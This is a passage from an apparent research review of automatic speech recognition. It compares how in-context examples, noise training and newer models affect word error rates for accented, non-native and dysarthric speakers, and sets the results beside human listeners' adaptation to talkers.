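|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly American (CMU-Arctic) | 2.5% | 2.7% | 1.9% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Non-native (L2-Arctic) | 6.5% | 10.5% | 6.5% | 6.4% | 6.2% |
| Spanish speakers in the United States (HEC) | 12.7% | 9.5% | 8.3% | 9.0% | 9.3% |

Some results differed greatly from the average. Giving the model one example made the non-native speakers' results much worse, perhaps because the model first had to infer the purpose of the examples. In the HEC collection, the WER for one of the seven speakers fell from 63.9% to 41.0%. Without that speaker, the collection's average would have fallen only from about 4.2% to 4.0%.

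Roll and colleagues also compared examples by the same speaker with examples by someone else with a similar background. The same speaker's examples were better by 1.1 points with four to six examples, but not with fewer or more. The team suggest that the model adapts first to the individual and then to the accent. But the WER for Korean speakers rose to about 15% with four and five examples and fell back to 4.3% with six. A few very inaccurate transcripts in that range could have produced the whole advantage.

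Meng and colleagues separated the possible sources of help more carefully. They tested six models on non-native speakers and chose the examples by speaker, by similar sounds or by similar words, but never included the test sentence itself. Random examples by other speakers did not help. The table averages the six models' error rates with four examples by the same speaker:

| Examples | Average WER |
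|---|---|
| None | 6.6% |
| Random sentences | 5.9% |
| Sentences with similar words, chosen using the model's own first transcript | 5.3% |
| Sentences with similar words, chosen using the correct transcript | 4.7% |

Examples in the same voice therefore removed about 0.7 points, and similar wording removed up to 1.2 more. Choosing sentences with similar sounds worked almost as well as choosing ones with similar words, which is unsurprising because sentences that share words also share sounds. The first two examples helped most.

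The gains were smaller on audiobooks and unscripted meetings. On the meetings, Phi-4 sometimes copied text from the examples when each transcript directly followed its recording. Whisper, which has no large language model, adapted about as well as the models that have one.

### Do similar learning curves mean similar mechanisms?

Roll and colleagues argue that the model's quick early improvement and later levelling off resemble human adaptation closely enough to suggest that the two share basic mechanisms. The shape of a curve is weak evidence for this. Suppose a system starts with a WER of 7%, of which 2 points are correctable, and each example removes 40% of the correctable part that remains:

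WER after n examples = 5 + 2 × 0.6ⁿ

The word error rate (WER) falls to 6.2% after one example, 5.3% after four and 5.0% after eight. Almost any system with a limited amount to learn will improve quickly at first and then level off, so this curve could come from a listener who learns a speaker's vowels or from a program that only collects likely words.

In *The Language-Specificity of Phonetic Adaptation to Talkers*, Cutler, Burchfield and Antoniou (2023) replaced the "f" or the "s" in words with a sound halfway between the two. Listeners who heard it in place of "f" in real words, such as "traffic", later classified more of the ambiguous sounds as "f". They had used their knowledge of the words to learn how the speaker pronounced "f". Native Mandarin speakers adapted in this way in Mandarin but not in English, although they did well on the English words, so people do not necessarily adapt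 this way in every language they know.

In Meng and colleagues' results, similar wording helped a lot, which suggests that much of a model's improvement comes from knowing which words to expect. The smaller benefit of the same voice could reflect an adjustment to pronunciation, but also to the microphone or the room. Cutler's method could test whether a model adjusts to pronunciation. Researchers would give the model examples in which the ambiguous sound replaces "f", then ask it to transcribe new words that could be heard either way, such as "knife" or "nice". If the model wrote "knife" more often after these examples than after ones in which the sound replaced "s", it would have learned about the sound itself.

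Even then, the comparison would be incomplete. Tan and Jaeger (2024) report in *Learning to understand an unfamiliar talker* that researchers still know little about how people's adaptation develops step by step, and have not tested basic predictions of the main theories. The conditions also differ, because Roll and Meng gave their models correct transcripts of the examples, whereas a listener on the phone has to work out the words alone.

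### Lower averages and narrower gaps

A gap between two styles can shrink in percentage points and stay about as large in relative terms, as with the accents in the call-centre test. The table therefore shows both error rates before and after each change:

| Change | Easier condition | Harder condition | Gap (points) | Harder ÷ easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From wav2vec 2.0 to Whisper large v2 (audiobooks, CORAAL) | 2.7% → 2.7% | 35.6% → 16.2% | 32.9 → 13.5 | 13.2 → 6.0 |
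| From Whisper large v2 to v3 (audiobooks, CORAAL) | 2.7% → 2.0% | 16.2% → 18.7% | 13.5 → 16.7 | 6.0 → 9.4 |
| Training with noise (clean, noisy) | 2.7% → 2.1% | 15.0% → 5.5% | 12.3 → 3.4 | 5.6 → 2.6 |
| Training with noise (familiar collection, other speakers) | 2.7% → 2.1% | 2.8% → 5.4% | 0.1 → 3.3 | 1.0 → 2.6 |
| Twelve examples (mostly American, non-native) | 2.5% → 1.6% | 6.5% → 6.2% | 4.0 → 4.6 | 2.6 → 3.9 |

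The gap between CORAAL and audiobooks reflects conversational speech and recording quality as well as accent. The last row is a cleaner comparison, because the American and non-native speakers read sentences from the same set. Examples lowered errors for both groups but helped the American group more, although Roll and colleagues present the method as a way to make recognition fairer. Within the mostly American collection, however, the gap between groups narrowed. WER fell from 3.2% to 1.9% for speakers with an Indian background and from 2.0% to 1.5% for US speakers.

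Gaps narrowed most when the new training data included the difficult condition or a good imitation of it. Wang and colleagues' synthetic speech nearly halved the errors for people with severe dysarthria, while those with mild dysarthria had little room for improvement. The severe group's final WER of 22.2% was still almost ten times the mild group's 2.3%. Generated handwriting showed the same pattern for a single manuscript.

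Grieggs and colleagues' loss lowers the average error, but they did not report results separately for easy and difficult handwriting. The loss penalises mistakes most heavily on lines that people read quickly, so it could widen the gap in accuracy between neat and untidy writers.
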